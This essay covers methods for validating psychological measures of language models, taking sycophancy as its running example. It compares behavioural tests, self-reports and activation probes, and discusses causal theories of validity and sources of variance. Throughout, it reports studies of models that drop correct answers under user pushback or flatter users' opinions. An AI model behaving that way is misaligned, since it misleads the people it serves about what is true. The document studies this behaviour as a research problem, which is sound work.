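# Manipulated and naturally occurring variance in validating psychological measures of language models

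## Three ways to measure a disposition, and two sources of difference

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Models built for much the same purpose still behave differently. For example, when a user insists on a wrong answer, some models give in while others keep to the right one. Researchers describe such differences as dispositions, or traits, meaning lasting tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations. They borrow tests from psychology to measure these dispositions, so they also face the problem of validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers think it measures. A valid measure is one whose scores capture the construct, which is the disposition as a theory defines it.

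One way to check validity is to take several measures of the same disposition and see whether they agree across cases where the disposition differs. Researchers can try to create these differences by prompting a model, training it further or altering its internal state while it runs, which gives them manipulated variance. They can also use naturally occurring variance, the differences that already exist between models.

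Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of truth or good advice, is a convenient case for testing whether three kinds of measures capture the same disposition. Researchers have counted how often models give in to users, asked models about their own tendencies, and trained classifiers on models' internal activity.

### Behaviour, self-report and probes

A behavioural measure is a score taken from what a model does in a task. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three for sycophancy. The first is how often the model switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user pushes back. The second is how often it mirrors a user's opinion on philosophy, politics or language research. The third, from the ELEPHANT benchmark, covers excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image the user wants to keep.

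It is unclear whether the behaviours called sycophantic belong together. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Nearly all the experts thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic. Benchmarks disagree too. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which scores models on giving in to factual rebuttals, and as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Behaviour is therefore not a gold standard for checking the other two methods, and a researcher who compares them with behaviour has to say which behaviour they chose and why.

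Self-report means a model's answers to questions about its own tendencies. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items of the form "I tend to ..." about sycophantic agreement and other habits, which models rate on a five-point scale. About half the items are reversed, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. This guards against indiscriminate agreement. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models often affirm both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". To measure this tendency, the researchers flipped the scores of the reversed items and subtracted their average from the average of the ordinary items. The difference averages close to zero for human respondents and would be 4 for a program that always strongly agreed.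 It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

The third method works on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a function, usually linear, that turns these numbers into a trait score. A common choice is logistic regression,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are weights fitted to labelled examples, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the response is sycophantic.

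Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) built such a probe in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They generated 3,000 conversation openings for each of two kinds of sycophancy. In the factual kind, a user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it and the user pushes back. In the opinion kind, the user states a strong view, the assistant stays neutral and the user pushes back. The model under study wrote the next reply, GPT-5 labelled the result, and the researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of each kind. They then fitted the regression to the activations at the end of each conversation.

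The probes did well on the kind of sycophancy they were derived from. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random sycophantic conversation above a random non-sycophantic one, was between 0.91 and 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. How well they did on other kinds depended on the model. In Gemma-3-12B the AUC stayed at 0.87 or above, but in Llama-3.1-8B it fell to 0.61 for the factual probe on opinion sycophancy and to 0.70 for the opinion probe on factual sycophancy. A "sycophancy probe" for Llama may therefore measure something much narrower than sycophancy in general.

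The probe's training labels also came from behaviour. As *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) explains for probes of this type, high accuracy means that the activations contain information predictive of sycophantic responses. The probe therefore provides little independent evidence about whether the behaviour reflects a disposition. *Don't Ask* (2026), which compares probes with numeric self-reports of affective states, warns of a similar problem: a probe applied at the moment of answering may pick up the rating the model is about to give instead of the state that the rating describes.

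Behaviour and activations also do not always sort cases in the same way. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier given only the output text told the modes apart with 57.8% accuracy, whereas the activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise inside models, concludes more generally that "shared behavioral labels do not guarantee shared mechanisms".

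### Why the scores have to differ

Suppose a model gives in to 30% of pushbacks, rates its own sycophancy at 2 out of 5 and gets an average probe score of 0.4. Do the three measures agree? The question has no answer, because the scales have nothing in common. With twenty models it does have one: the models that give in most should also have the highest self-ratings and the highest probe scores. The usual summary is the correlation coefficient. For cases $i$ with scores $x_i$ on one measure and $y_i$ on the other,

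$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages. It runs from −1, when one measure falls in exact proportion as the other rises, to +1, when they rise together. Everything in the formula is a deviation from an average. If all cases have the same score on either measure, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and if they differ only by noise, it gives a number about noise.

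Sühr and colleagues had this problem when they tried to find out which questionnaire items rise and fall together in a model's answers. When they neither used personas nor fixed the first answer to create some variety, the answers varied too little to analyse, even at a higher temperature (the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random). This kind of validation needs variance, so the researcher has to find a source of it.

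### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. A measure also needs discriminant validity, a weak association with measures of different traits. A self-report scale for sycophancy, for example, might correlate well with sycophantic behaviour only because both respond to something broader, such as how far developers trained the model to please. Campbell and Fiske (1959) made this second requirement explicit in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Their classic example of a test that fails it is a test of social intelligence, whose parts correlated with tests of general mental alertness at least as strongly as with one another.

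Their remedy was to measure several traits by several methods and set out every correlation in one table. For sycophancy and caution (a readiness to refuse or hedge), it would look like this:

| | Sycophancy, behaviour | Caution, behaviour | Sycophancy, self-report | Caution, self-report | Sycophancy, probe | Caution, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy, behaviour** | repeat | | | | | |
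| **Caution, behaviour** | low (same method) | repeat | | | | |
| **Sycophancy, self-report** | high | low | repeat | | | |
| **Caution, self-report** | low | high | low (same method) | repeat | | |
| **Sycophancy, probe** | high | low | high | low | repeat | |
| **Caution, probe** | low | high | low | high | low (same method) | repeat |

The "repeat" cells hold reliabilities, the correlations between two administrations of the same measure. Campbell and Fiske wanted the "high" cells to differ clearly from zero and to be large enough to encourage further work. Each should also exceed the "low" cells in its row and column, where the two measures share neither trait nor method. They observed that published tests often failed this requirement. A harder requirement is that each "high" cell also exceed the "low (same method)" cells. Finally, the correlations among traits should follow the same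 pattern for every method. Checking this takes at least three traits, because two traits, as in the table above, yield only one correlation per method.

A low correlation between measures of two traits need not be zero. If cautious models really are less sycophantic, valid measures of caution and sycophancy will correlate negatively, and the comparison has to allow for that correlation.

The "low (same method)" cells cause the most trouble because of method variance, the systematic differences in scores that come from how a trait is measured. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 on the courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive of schoolchildren. Peer ratings of the four traits correlated with one another at .63 to .78, while a peer rating and a word-association test of the same trait correlated at .10 to .16. The ratings apparently measured popularity with classmates much more than courtesy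 or honesty. Agree bias could similarly distort a model's self-reports by raising every scale at once. The problem is more fundamental for sycophancy, because readiness to agree is close to the trait itself. Campbell and Fiske had already noted that one tester's unwanted response habit may be what another tester wants to measure.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) shows how much the discriminant conditions matter. It applies three of the four conditions to models playing assigned characters, with 75 characters per set-up, six facets of personality and three methods. Measures of the same facet correlated at 0.73 on average, and 99% of 360 tests found a correlation reliably above zero. Only 68% of the tests met all three conditions, so nearly a third showed convergence but failed once other traits were included in the comparison.

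The matrix also depends on how different the methods are. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between maximally similar methods and validity is agreement between maximally different ones. Comparing pushback behaviour with a probe fitted to labels of that behaviour is closer to a test of reliability. A stronger test would compare the probe with another kind of behaviour, or with self-reports from separate conversations. Correlations alone, however favourable, would not satisfy a theorist who holds that a measure is valid only if the trait causes the scores.

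### Cronbach's two disciplines

The matrix doesn't specify where the differences between cases should come from. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1957), his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Lee Cronbach had already argued that psychology was split over this question. Experimental psychologists studied only the variation they created themselves, while correlational psychologists studied the variation that already existed between individuals, groups and species.

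Experimental and correlational researchers each treat as error the variance that the other studies. An experimenter comparing two treatments hopes that people within each group will respond alike, so individual differences count as error. A correlational researcher studies those individual differences and wants everyone tested under the same conditions, so differences in treatment count as error. Experiments allow tight control and confident claims about causes, but correlational studies can examine variables that no one has learned to control.

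Cronbach thought that test validation needs both correlational and experimental methods, using anxiety as an example. To find out whether a test measures anxiety, researchers check whether its scores behave as the theory of anxiety predicts. Correlational methods can test the prediction that certain groups differ in anxiety. But the theory also predicts that anxiety, and so the score, changes with experience and situation, which only an experiment can test. If a test's scores separated anxious from calm people but didn't change when something frightening happened, the test would meet only the first prediction.

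Another example in the address concerns ego involvement, or how much people feel their self-esteem is at stake in a task. One psychologist measures it with a personality test and compares high scorers with low scorers. Another experimentally increases it in one of two matched groups. Cronbach argued that they may regard both procedures as embodying the same construct to the extent that results from the two sources of variance agree. Cronbach also wanted a united discipline to study interactions, in which the same treatment affects different individuals differently.

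The argument applies fairly directly to sycophancy. A theory of sycophancy should predict which existing models are more sycophantic than others, and what changes when someone trains or prompts a model in a certain way. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues cite one finding about training, that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them substantially more sycophantic.

### What counts as one case

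In human psychology the case is nearly always a person. For language models there are at least three candidates: a whole model, one model under a particular prompt, and a trained copy of a model.

Contreras takes whole models. The sample is 25 models from 17 developers, and although each model answered every item 30 times, the analysis gives each model a total weight of one. Repetition makes a model's score more precise without adding to the number of cases, which stays at 25. This approach assumes that models differ from one another in some stable way, and Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tested that assumption with models' ratings of words. They split the rating of word $i$ by model $j$ on repetition $k$ into parts, which one can write as

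$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of word $i$ shared across models, $b_j$ is model $j$'s general tendency to rate high or low, $c_{ij}$ is model $j$'s specific deviation on word $i$, and $e_{ijk}$ is noise. The deviations $c_{ij}$ were not reducible to rating tendencies or noise, and they formed a coherent pattern distinctive to each model across different sets of ratings, so models are individuals at least in this sense.

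The second candidate is a single model given many different prompts, which produces many cases with little effort. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave personality questionnaires to each of 18 models under 1,250 combinations of short biographies and instructions, and treated each model's results much as a psychologist treats answers from 1,250 people. The third candidate is a set of trained copies of one model. An experimenter can train the copies towards different levels of a trait, which gives manipulated variance. The cases can also be versions of a model from different stages of training, as in *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

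Researchers have not settled whether one model is an individual or a population, and Sühr and colleagues treated it as both in a single paper. They compared each model's agree bias with that of about a million human respondents, as if the model were one more person, and then used personas to draw a sample of 100 questionnaires from each model. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language model psychometrics* that this choice changes what one measures, because default settings test a model's own tendencies and role-playing prompts test how well it can take on others. They cite evidence that the values a model expresses by default and those it expresses on instruction depend on partly different internal components. If so, a questionnaire could measure assigned characters very well but reveal little about the model's own tendencies.

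Incidental variance, which fits neither of the two main kinds, consists of differences within one model that arise from settings not aimed at the trait. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) ran each of 11 models under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt (a model's standing instructions). The researchers chose these settings, so the differences did not occur naturally, but they did not choose them to make a model more or less sycophantic, so they did not manipulate the trait either. The biographies that Serapio-García and colleagues used come close to producing incidental variance, since a line about a favourite food or a peanut allergy specifies no level of any personality trait. In a separate stage, the same researchers manipulated traits by telling models how extraverted or agreeable to be, at nine levels.

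Incidental variance is easy to obtain, but it may contain hardly any difference in the disposition, because a lasting tendency should not change with the random seed. Kocielnik and colleagues found a within-model correlation of 0.47 between stated intentions and behaviour when the questionnaire and the sycophancy task shared a conversation, and −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. They attribute the difference to priming by the model's earlier answers, which remain in its context in a shared conversation. The −0.07 is only weak evidence that the questionnaire lacks convergent validity, because sycophantic behaviour under the same settings correlated at just −0.02 between the two kinds of session. There is therefore no sign that the settings produced stable differences in sycophancy for a questionnaire to track.

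## What causal theories of validity require

A questionnaire can track a disposition only where the disposition varies, and one theory includes this condition in its definition of validity. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, a sycophancy questionnaire would be valid if models have a sycophantic tendency and differences in that tendency cause differences in their answers.

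The definition allows other causes to affect scores. If answers also depend on a habit of agreeing with every item, the questionnaire is less precise but can still be valid. A perfect correlation between scores and the attribute does not establish validity. Suppose that among all existing models, the more sycophantic ones always wrote longer replies. A word counter would rank those models perfectly by sycophancy without measuring it, and the ranking would fail if someone trained a sycophantic model to be brief. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study the processes by which an attribute affects scores, rather than its relations with other attributes.

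### Networks and arguments

They reject the older account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). On this account, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connect constructs with one another and with observable things. A valid test's scores have to fit those laws. In the paper's example, a test of proneness to anxiety correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, so it is fairly safe to reject the idea that the test really measures academic ambition.

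This theory is only partly correlational, because the network can include experimental results. Cronbach and Meehl consider a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than a retest after whatever happened to occur in between. In one of their examples, a rise in pupils' test scores after coaching counts in the test's favour if their intellectual performance in school also rises, and against it if only the scores rise. But they treat an experiment as just one more part of the network, and the construct is still "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

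Another tradition, associated with the test theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, treats validity as a property of the interpretation and use of test scores rather than of the test. An interpretation is valid to the extent that evidence and argument support it, and for Messick the evidence includes the consequences of testing. Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, calls the two positions "validity as measurement" and "validity as justification". *Whose consensus is it anyway?* traces many of the conceptual problems to the use of "valid" for both a factual claim about a test and an evaluative claim about an interpretation, which need not involve measurement.

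Followers of Messick and Kane can object that establishing a causal path from trait to score settles very little in practice. A company deciding whether to release a model based on its sycophancy score also needs to know what score is acceptable and what happens if the score is wrong. The causal theorist can answer that these questions are about the company's decision, and that whether the questionnaire measures sycophancy doesn't depend on what the company does.

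A harder objection from Cronbach and Meehl's followers is that nobody can tell which attribute caused a score without a theory of how attributes behave. Borsboom and colleagues had themselves conceded in 2003 that researchers can't identify most unobserved attributes independently of the scores those attributes are supposed to explain, and that any causal account of measurement therefore risks circularity. It seems reasonable to use the causal definition to say what must be true of a valid test, and the nomological network as a large part of how researchers find out whether it is true.

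### Differences between models and changes within a model

"Variation" in the causal definition can mean differences between individuals or change within one individual. The distinction matters here because naturally occurring variance consists of differences between individuals, while prompting or training a single model produces change within that model.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden published *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* in 2003, a year before they published the definition. They argued that evidence about differences between people does not carry over to what happens inside a person. A latent variable is an unobserved variable included in a statistical model to explain why several scores rise and fall together. Among people with the same value of the latent variable, the scores should be unrelated.

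Suppose that models at a certain level of sycophancy give in to a certain pushback 70% of the time. Each model might give in on 70% of occasions, or 70% of the models might always give in and the others never. With one observation per model, the two cases look identical. Borsboom and colleagues make this point with intelligence test items. They regard the usual assumption that one statistical model holds both within and between people as untestable, because a test would require asking someone the same question repeatedly and wiping their memory each time. This obstacle mostly disappears for language models. A model with no added memory feature starts each conversation afresh, so a researcher can repeat the same pushback a thousand times and count how often the model gives in. But the count only describes the model at its present level of sycophancy, and doesn't show what it would do at another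 level.

The 2003 argument centres on that missing piece. One example is the claim that Einstein would have scored lower on an intelligence test had he been less intelligent. According to Borsboom and colleagues, the statistical model supports only a comparison between people, in which someone less intelligent, drawn from the same population in Einstein's place, would have scored lower. It doesn't support a claim about a cause at work in Einstein, because it treats his intelligence as a constant, and a constant can't covary with anything. They contrast this with height. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller person, so differences in height demonstrably have the same effect within and between people. No one had shown this for intelligence.

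The structure of differences between individuals can be very unlike the structure within each of them. The paper cites simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which each simulated person followed a different statistical model, with one latent variable for one person, two for another, and so on. A model with only one or two latent variables still fitted the differences between these people very well. Borsboom and colleagues therefore sort constructs into three types. A construct is locally homogeneous if the same structure holds between individuals and within each of them, as may be true of moods. It is locally heterogeneous if individuals have different internal structures. It is locally irrelevant if it is so stable that an individual's repeated scores vary only by error. A language model's lasting tendencies are of this last type as long as nobody retrains or steers the model.

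In 2015, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to the idea that a latent variable can be a cause between individuals without being a cause within any of them. His objection relies on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which X is a cause if setting its value from outside, written $do(X = x)$, would change the effect. Weinberger argued that a variable that is a cause in a population must also be a cause in at least one part of that population, and ultimately in at least one individual. Anyone who says that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores is then committed to saying that changing some person's intelligence, say John's, would change his scores.

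Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a position on a latent variable is relative, like an IQ score. Suppose John stands one standard deviation above the mean, so that his score is 1. The operation $do(g_{\text{John}} = 0)$ can be carried out by making John less intelligent. It can also be carried out by raising everybody else until the mean rises from 0 to 1 while the standard deviation $\sigma$ stays at 1, because

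$$g^*_{\text{John}} = \frac{1 - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{1 - 1}{1} = 0.$$

Nothing about John has changed in the second case. Smoking is different, because whether John smokes doesn't depend on other people, and an intervention on smoking has to change the smoker. Borsboom compares the relative kind of claim to winning a race. "If Nibali had finished second, he would not have worn the yellow jersey" is true even if he rides the same race and finishes second because someone else rides faster.

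The reply works logically, but only if the test score is also relative, because John's raw number of correct answers would not change when everyone else improved. Borsboom does not find the resulting interpretation desirable or plausible, and grants that it cannot support what psychologists usually do with such models, like studying the effect of antidepressants on depression.

These positions require different evidence. On the 2003 view, a ranking of existing models is the right evidence for a claim about how models differ. A study that makes one model more sycophantic tests a separate claim about that model, and a researcher needs further evidence to connect the two. If Weinberger is right, the ranking supports a causal claim only when changing the disposition would change the scores of at least some of the ranked models, and the natural way to check this is to use manipulated variance.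 Borsboom's 2015 reply allows naturally occurring variance to support a causal claim by itself, but only a claim about relative positions. Such a claim is of little use to a developer who wants to know whether a self-report will show that retraining has made a model less sycophantic. Weinberger's requirement is much easier to meet for models than for people, because a researcher can copy a model and change only the copy.

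### Four explanations of one correlation

Suppose that self-reported sycophancy and sycophantic behaviour correlate at 0.49. At least four causal structures could produce this correlation. In the diagrams below, $R$ is the self-report, $B$ the behaviour, $D$ the disposition, $P$ a prompt and $T$ a developer's style of post-training. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

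| Explanation | Diagram | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Common disposition | $R \leftarrow D \rightarrow B$ | A model's sycophancy affects both its self-report and its behaviour |
| Carry-over | $R \rightarrow B$ | The self-report is still in the conversation when the task begins and influences the model's replies |
| Separate prompt effects | $R \leftarrow P \rightarrow B$ | An instruction to be agreeable changes the self-report and the behaviour by different routes |
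| Shared background | $R \leftarrow T \rightarrow B$ | Some developers train models to describe themselves as candid and, separately, to hold on to correct answers |

The correlation between self-report and behaviour alone doesn't show which causal explanation is correct. A common disposition that correlates at 0.7 with each score would produce a correlation of $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ between them. So would a prompt or a post-training style with the same two correlations, or a direct effect of 0.49 from self-report to behaviour.

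If a common disposition causes both the self-report and the behaviour, the two should correlate in observational data even when the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations, and even among models with similar post-training, provided those models still differ in sycophancy. Changing the disposition experimentally should change both scores. Editing the self-report in the transcript, for example from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", should not change the behaviour.

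Under carry-over, that same edit changes the behaviour. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that consistency between a model's earlier and later answers can result from how models generate text, in which case it is not evidence of an underlying construct. An observer would see a correlation when the measures share a conversation but not when they are taken in separate ones, which is the pattern Kocielnik and colleagues found. Reversing the order of the measures reverses the direction of causation, since a model that has just given in to a user may describe itself as a pushover because the conversation contains evidence of that.

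It is harder to detect when a prompt affects each score separately. An observer who collects scores under many prompts would find a correlation even across separate conversations, as long as each pair of conversations opens with the same prompt. The correlation would disappear if the prompt were held fixed. An experimenter who varies the prompt has a harder problem, because this moves both scores, just as changing a common disposition would. Lin gives the example of a question that begins "Everyone agrees with X". It may make agreement more likely simply because words of agreement tend to follow such sentences in training text, with nothing in the model that corresponds to social pressure. An instruction to be agreeable could likewise change questionnaire answers and task replies without changing any disposition that links them. It would then be what methodologists call a fat-handed intervention,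 one that changes variables other than its target.

One check uses the size of the changes. Suppose that both scores depend on the disposition in a straight-line fashion:

$$R = aD + e_R, \qquad B = bD + e_B,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers and the $e$ terms are noise. An intervention that shifts the disposition by $d$ shifts the average self-report by $ad$ and the average behaviour by $bd$. The ratio of the two shifts is $a/b$, however strong the intervention. If one prompt raises both scores by equal amounts, and another raises self-reports just as much but leaves behaviour unchanged, then at least one of the prompts is not acting through the disposition alone. Prompts that all pass this check could still share a flaw, so it helps to include a very different intervention, such as further training.

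When the correlation comes from a shared background, an observer who compares models is likely to be misled, because it appears across models, in separate conversations and under a standard prompt, just as it would with a common disposition. Checking whether the correlation holds among models with the same post-training can help distinguish the two. The worry is realistic because, as Lin points out, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that human raters prefer, can induce biases towards agreement and socially desirable answers. Models may then endorse questionnaire items because training rewarded such endorsements. By contrast, an experimenter who made a single model more sycophantic would see its behaviour change but not its self-report.

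Post-training is a rival explanation only if it affects each of the two scores by a separate route. If post-training makes a model more sycophantic, and the sycophancy affects both scores, then post-training is only the source of that disposition.

Observation and experiment therefore rule out different explanations. A difference between two models under the same prompt can't be due to the prompt, and a difference between two copies of one model can't be due to differences in developers' styles. Several of these structures may also operate at once. Researchers with data from many models under many prompts can detect some of these combinations by separating the slope within models from the slope between them.

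### What an intervention can reveal that observation cannot

Interventions can distinguish causal structures that fit observational data equally well. Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, use an example in which fear and loathing are unrelated among people with the same level of depression. Depression may cause both feelings. Alternatively, fear may cause depression, which then causes loathing, or loathing may cause depression, which then causes fear. All three structures predict the same observations. If an experimenter changes depression, however, both feelings change in the first structure, only loathing changes in the second, and only fear changes in the third.

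Research on human intelligence has a similar problem. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which could be because the abilities share a common cause or because they strengthen one another as they develop. Protzko (2016) argued that cognitive training, which tries to raise one ability such as working memory, is valuable partly because it can test theories of how abilities are related. Raising working memory should eventually raise some other abilities if they strengthen one another, but not if they only share a common cause.

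Romeijn and Williamson's main result concerns a different difficulty. Even when the causal structure is known, observation may not reveal how strongly the latent variable affects each score. In their simplest case depression is unobserved and causes fear and loathing, and each of the three is either present or absent. A share $\delta$ of people are depressed. The chance of fear is $\phi_1$ for depressed people and $\phi_0$ for others, and the chance of loathing is $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_0$. The proportion of people with both feelings is then

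$$p_{11} = \delta\,\phi_1\lambda_1 + (1-\delta)\,\phi_0\lambda_0,$$

and similar equations hold for fear alone and loathing alone. The proportion with neither feeling is whatever remains. That gives three equations for five unknowns, so infinitely many solutions fit, and more data of the same kind can't help.

Invented figures show what this means. Both of the following hypotheses predict exactly the same observations:

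| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 50% | 50% |
| Fear, if depressed / if not | 80% / 20% | 95% / 5% |
| Loathing, if depressed / if not | 80% / 20% | 70% / 30% |
| *Predicted:* both feelings | 34% | 34% |
| *Predicted:* fear only | 16% | 16% |
| *Predicted:* loathing only | 16% | 16% |

Under hypothesis A, fear and loathing are equally good signs of depression, while under hypothesis B, fear is a nearly perfect sign and loathing is a poor one. Suppose a treatment reduces depression by an unknown amount, and fear and loathing each fall from 50% to 32%. Under A, we would expect this result if 20% of people are still depressed. Under B, the fall in fear requires that 30% still be depressed, but then loathing should have fallen only to 42%, so the data rule out B.

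In general, the treatment adds three equations but only one unknown, the new share of depressed people $\delta'$, so there are now six equations in six unknowns. Romeijn and Williamson prove that if a solution exists, it is unique except for a mirror image in which "depressed" and "not depressed" swap places. Knowing whether the treatment helps or harms is enough to choose between the two. Some extreme frequencies still allow infinitely many solutions. Some combinations of frequencies have no solution, which suggests that the model is wrong.

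For sycophancy, one could replace fear and loathing with self-reports and giving in to pushback, and replace the treatment with a round of training. The result would indicate which measure is the better sign of the disposition. But the method requires strong assumptions. The disposition has to cause both scores, and the assumed causal structure has to be at least roughly right. The training must also not change how the disposition affects each score, though it may change other things that don't cause the scores. Training a model to deny that it flatters people breaks this condition, because it changes self-reports at every level of sycophancy. The equations would often still have a solution in that case, but an incorrect one.

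A third measure, such as a probe, can help expose a violated assumption. Three yes-or-no measures give seven free frequencies and seven unknowns before the intervention. Data from after the intervention bring the totals to fourteen frequencies and eight unknowns, which leaves six surplus equations for checking the assumptions. But most real measures of models are graded rather than yes-or-no, and Romeijn and Williamson consider their proof of principle still far from addressing the practical concerns of psychometricians.

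### Whether the disposition exists

All of this assumes the first half of the causal definition, that the attribute exists. Lin considers this the critical point for language models and builds it into a "dual-validity framework", which combines psychometric work on what a score means with experimental methods for establishing whether a manipulation caused a change. Studies of language models need both because the same output is often both a sign of the trait and the outcome of the experiment. An experiment with an unreliable measure tests noise, and the results of a confounded experiment may look like evidence for a construct when they come from the wording of a prompt.

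One study that Lin cites found that relabelling the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. In another, Llama 2 70B scored higher than GPT-4 and human participants on a test of recognising social blunders. But the model had a rigid bias towards judging that characters did not know the relevant facts, which happened to be the right answer. When researchers changed the stories to imply that a character did know, the model failed to adjust. Its high scores were caused by something other than the ability the test was supposed to measure.

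Under the framework, more ambitious claims need more evidence. Someone who uses a model to sort texts mainly needs to show that the sorting is accurate and reliable. Someone who describes a model's own dispositions needs evidence that the scores measure a construct. Claims that models simulate people or explain human thinking need still more evidence.

Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical regularity that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a persisting self and a body that threats can harm, and no one has established these in current models. Good statistics don't remove the doubt about what such a response measures. Borsboom and colleagues mention a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher treated the outcomes as answers to test items.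 The data fit a standard latent-variable model perfectly, although the tosses measured no ability.

As a remedy, Lin proposes developing computational analogues of psychological constructs, which keep a construct's role in theory without assuming human mechanisms. The analogue of conscientiousness might be organising responses systematically and pursuing a goal consistently, with no claim about self-discipline. Sycophancy needs little adaptation because its definition doesn't attribute feelings to the model.

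Its existence as a single disposition is less certain. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish variables that cause their indicators from variables that only summarise them. Socioeconomic status is a summary, because researchers compute it from income, education and neighbourhood, and a pay rise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it. An average of giving in to pushback, mirroring opinions and protecting a user's self-image may also be a summary, if three separate habits produce the three behaviours. Such an average causes neither the behaviours nor a model's answers about itself, so on the causal definition no questionnaire could validly measure it, though a questionnaire could still validly measure one of the habits. An intervention that changes how readily a model gives in to pushback, without training it on the other two behaviours, would provide some evidence. If the other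 two also change, a single disposition becomes more plausible, though the intervention may have affected several habits at once.

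## How the source of variance changes a correlation

An experimenter can make copies of a model differ in sycophancy far more than existing models do. This wider spread raises the correlation between two measures, even if neither measure has improved.

Suppose each case has some level of sycophancy $\theta$, and that behaviour $B$ and self-report $S$ each equal that level plus noise:

$$B = \theta + e_B, \qquad S = \theta + e_S.$$

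The two noise terms are unrelated to each other and to $\theta$, and each has a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1. Since $\theta$ is all that the scores have in common, their correlation depends only on the variance of $\theta$, written $\sigma_\theta^2$:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + 1}.$$

Existing models may differ little, because developers train nearly all of them to be helpful assistants. If $\sigma_\theta^2$ is 0.25, the correlation is $0.25/1.25 = 0.20$. If an experimenter instructs some copies of a model to flatter and others to be blunt, $\sigma_\theta^2$ might rise to 4, which would raise the correlation to $4/5 = 0.80$. The typical error in the self-reports is the same in both settings, so the higher correlation does not mean that the questionnaire works better in the experiment.

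The experimenter can get almost any positive correlation by choosing how far the instructions move $\theta$. Instructions that move it by 1 in either direction give a correlation of 0.50, and instructions that move it by 3 give 0.90.

### The same correlations without a trait

A correlation of 0.80 doesn't even require a trait. Let $Z$ be $+1$ when a conversation opens with an instruction to be agreeable and $-1$ when it opens with an instruction to be blunt, with half the conversations of each kind. Suppose the instruction moves the two scores by separate routes:

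$$B = 2Z + e_B, \qquad S = 2Z + e_S.$$

The term $2Z$ has a variance of 4, so the correlation is again $4/5 = 0.80$.

Computing the correlation separately for each instruction can help. Suppose the instruction does shift $\theta$ by 2 in either direction, and models under the same instruction still differ in $\theta$ with a variance of 0.25. The correlation is then $4.25/5.25 = 0.81$ across all conversations and 0.20 among conversations with the same instruction. If there is no trait, the second correlation is zero.

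This check fails if the instruction brings every model to the same level of sycophancy, because the correlation within each condition is then zero whether or not the trait exists. It also requires about 194 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 at the 5% significance level.

Even a clear correlation of 0.20 within conditions would show only that the two measures share a source of variance besides the instruction. Models might differ in a real trait with a variance of 0.25, while the instruction changes the two scores through separate routes without changing that trait. The data would look the same if the instruction did change the trait, with a correlation of 0.81 overall and 0.20 within conditions.

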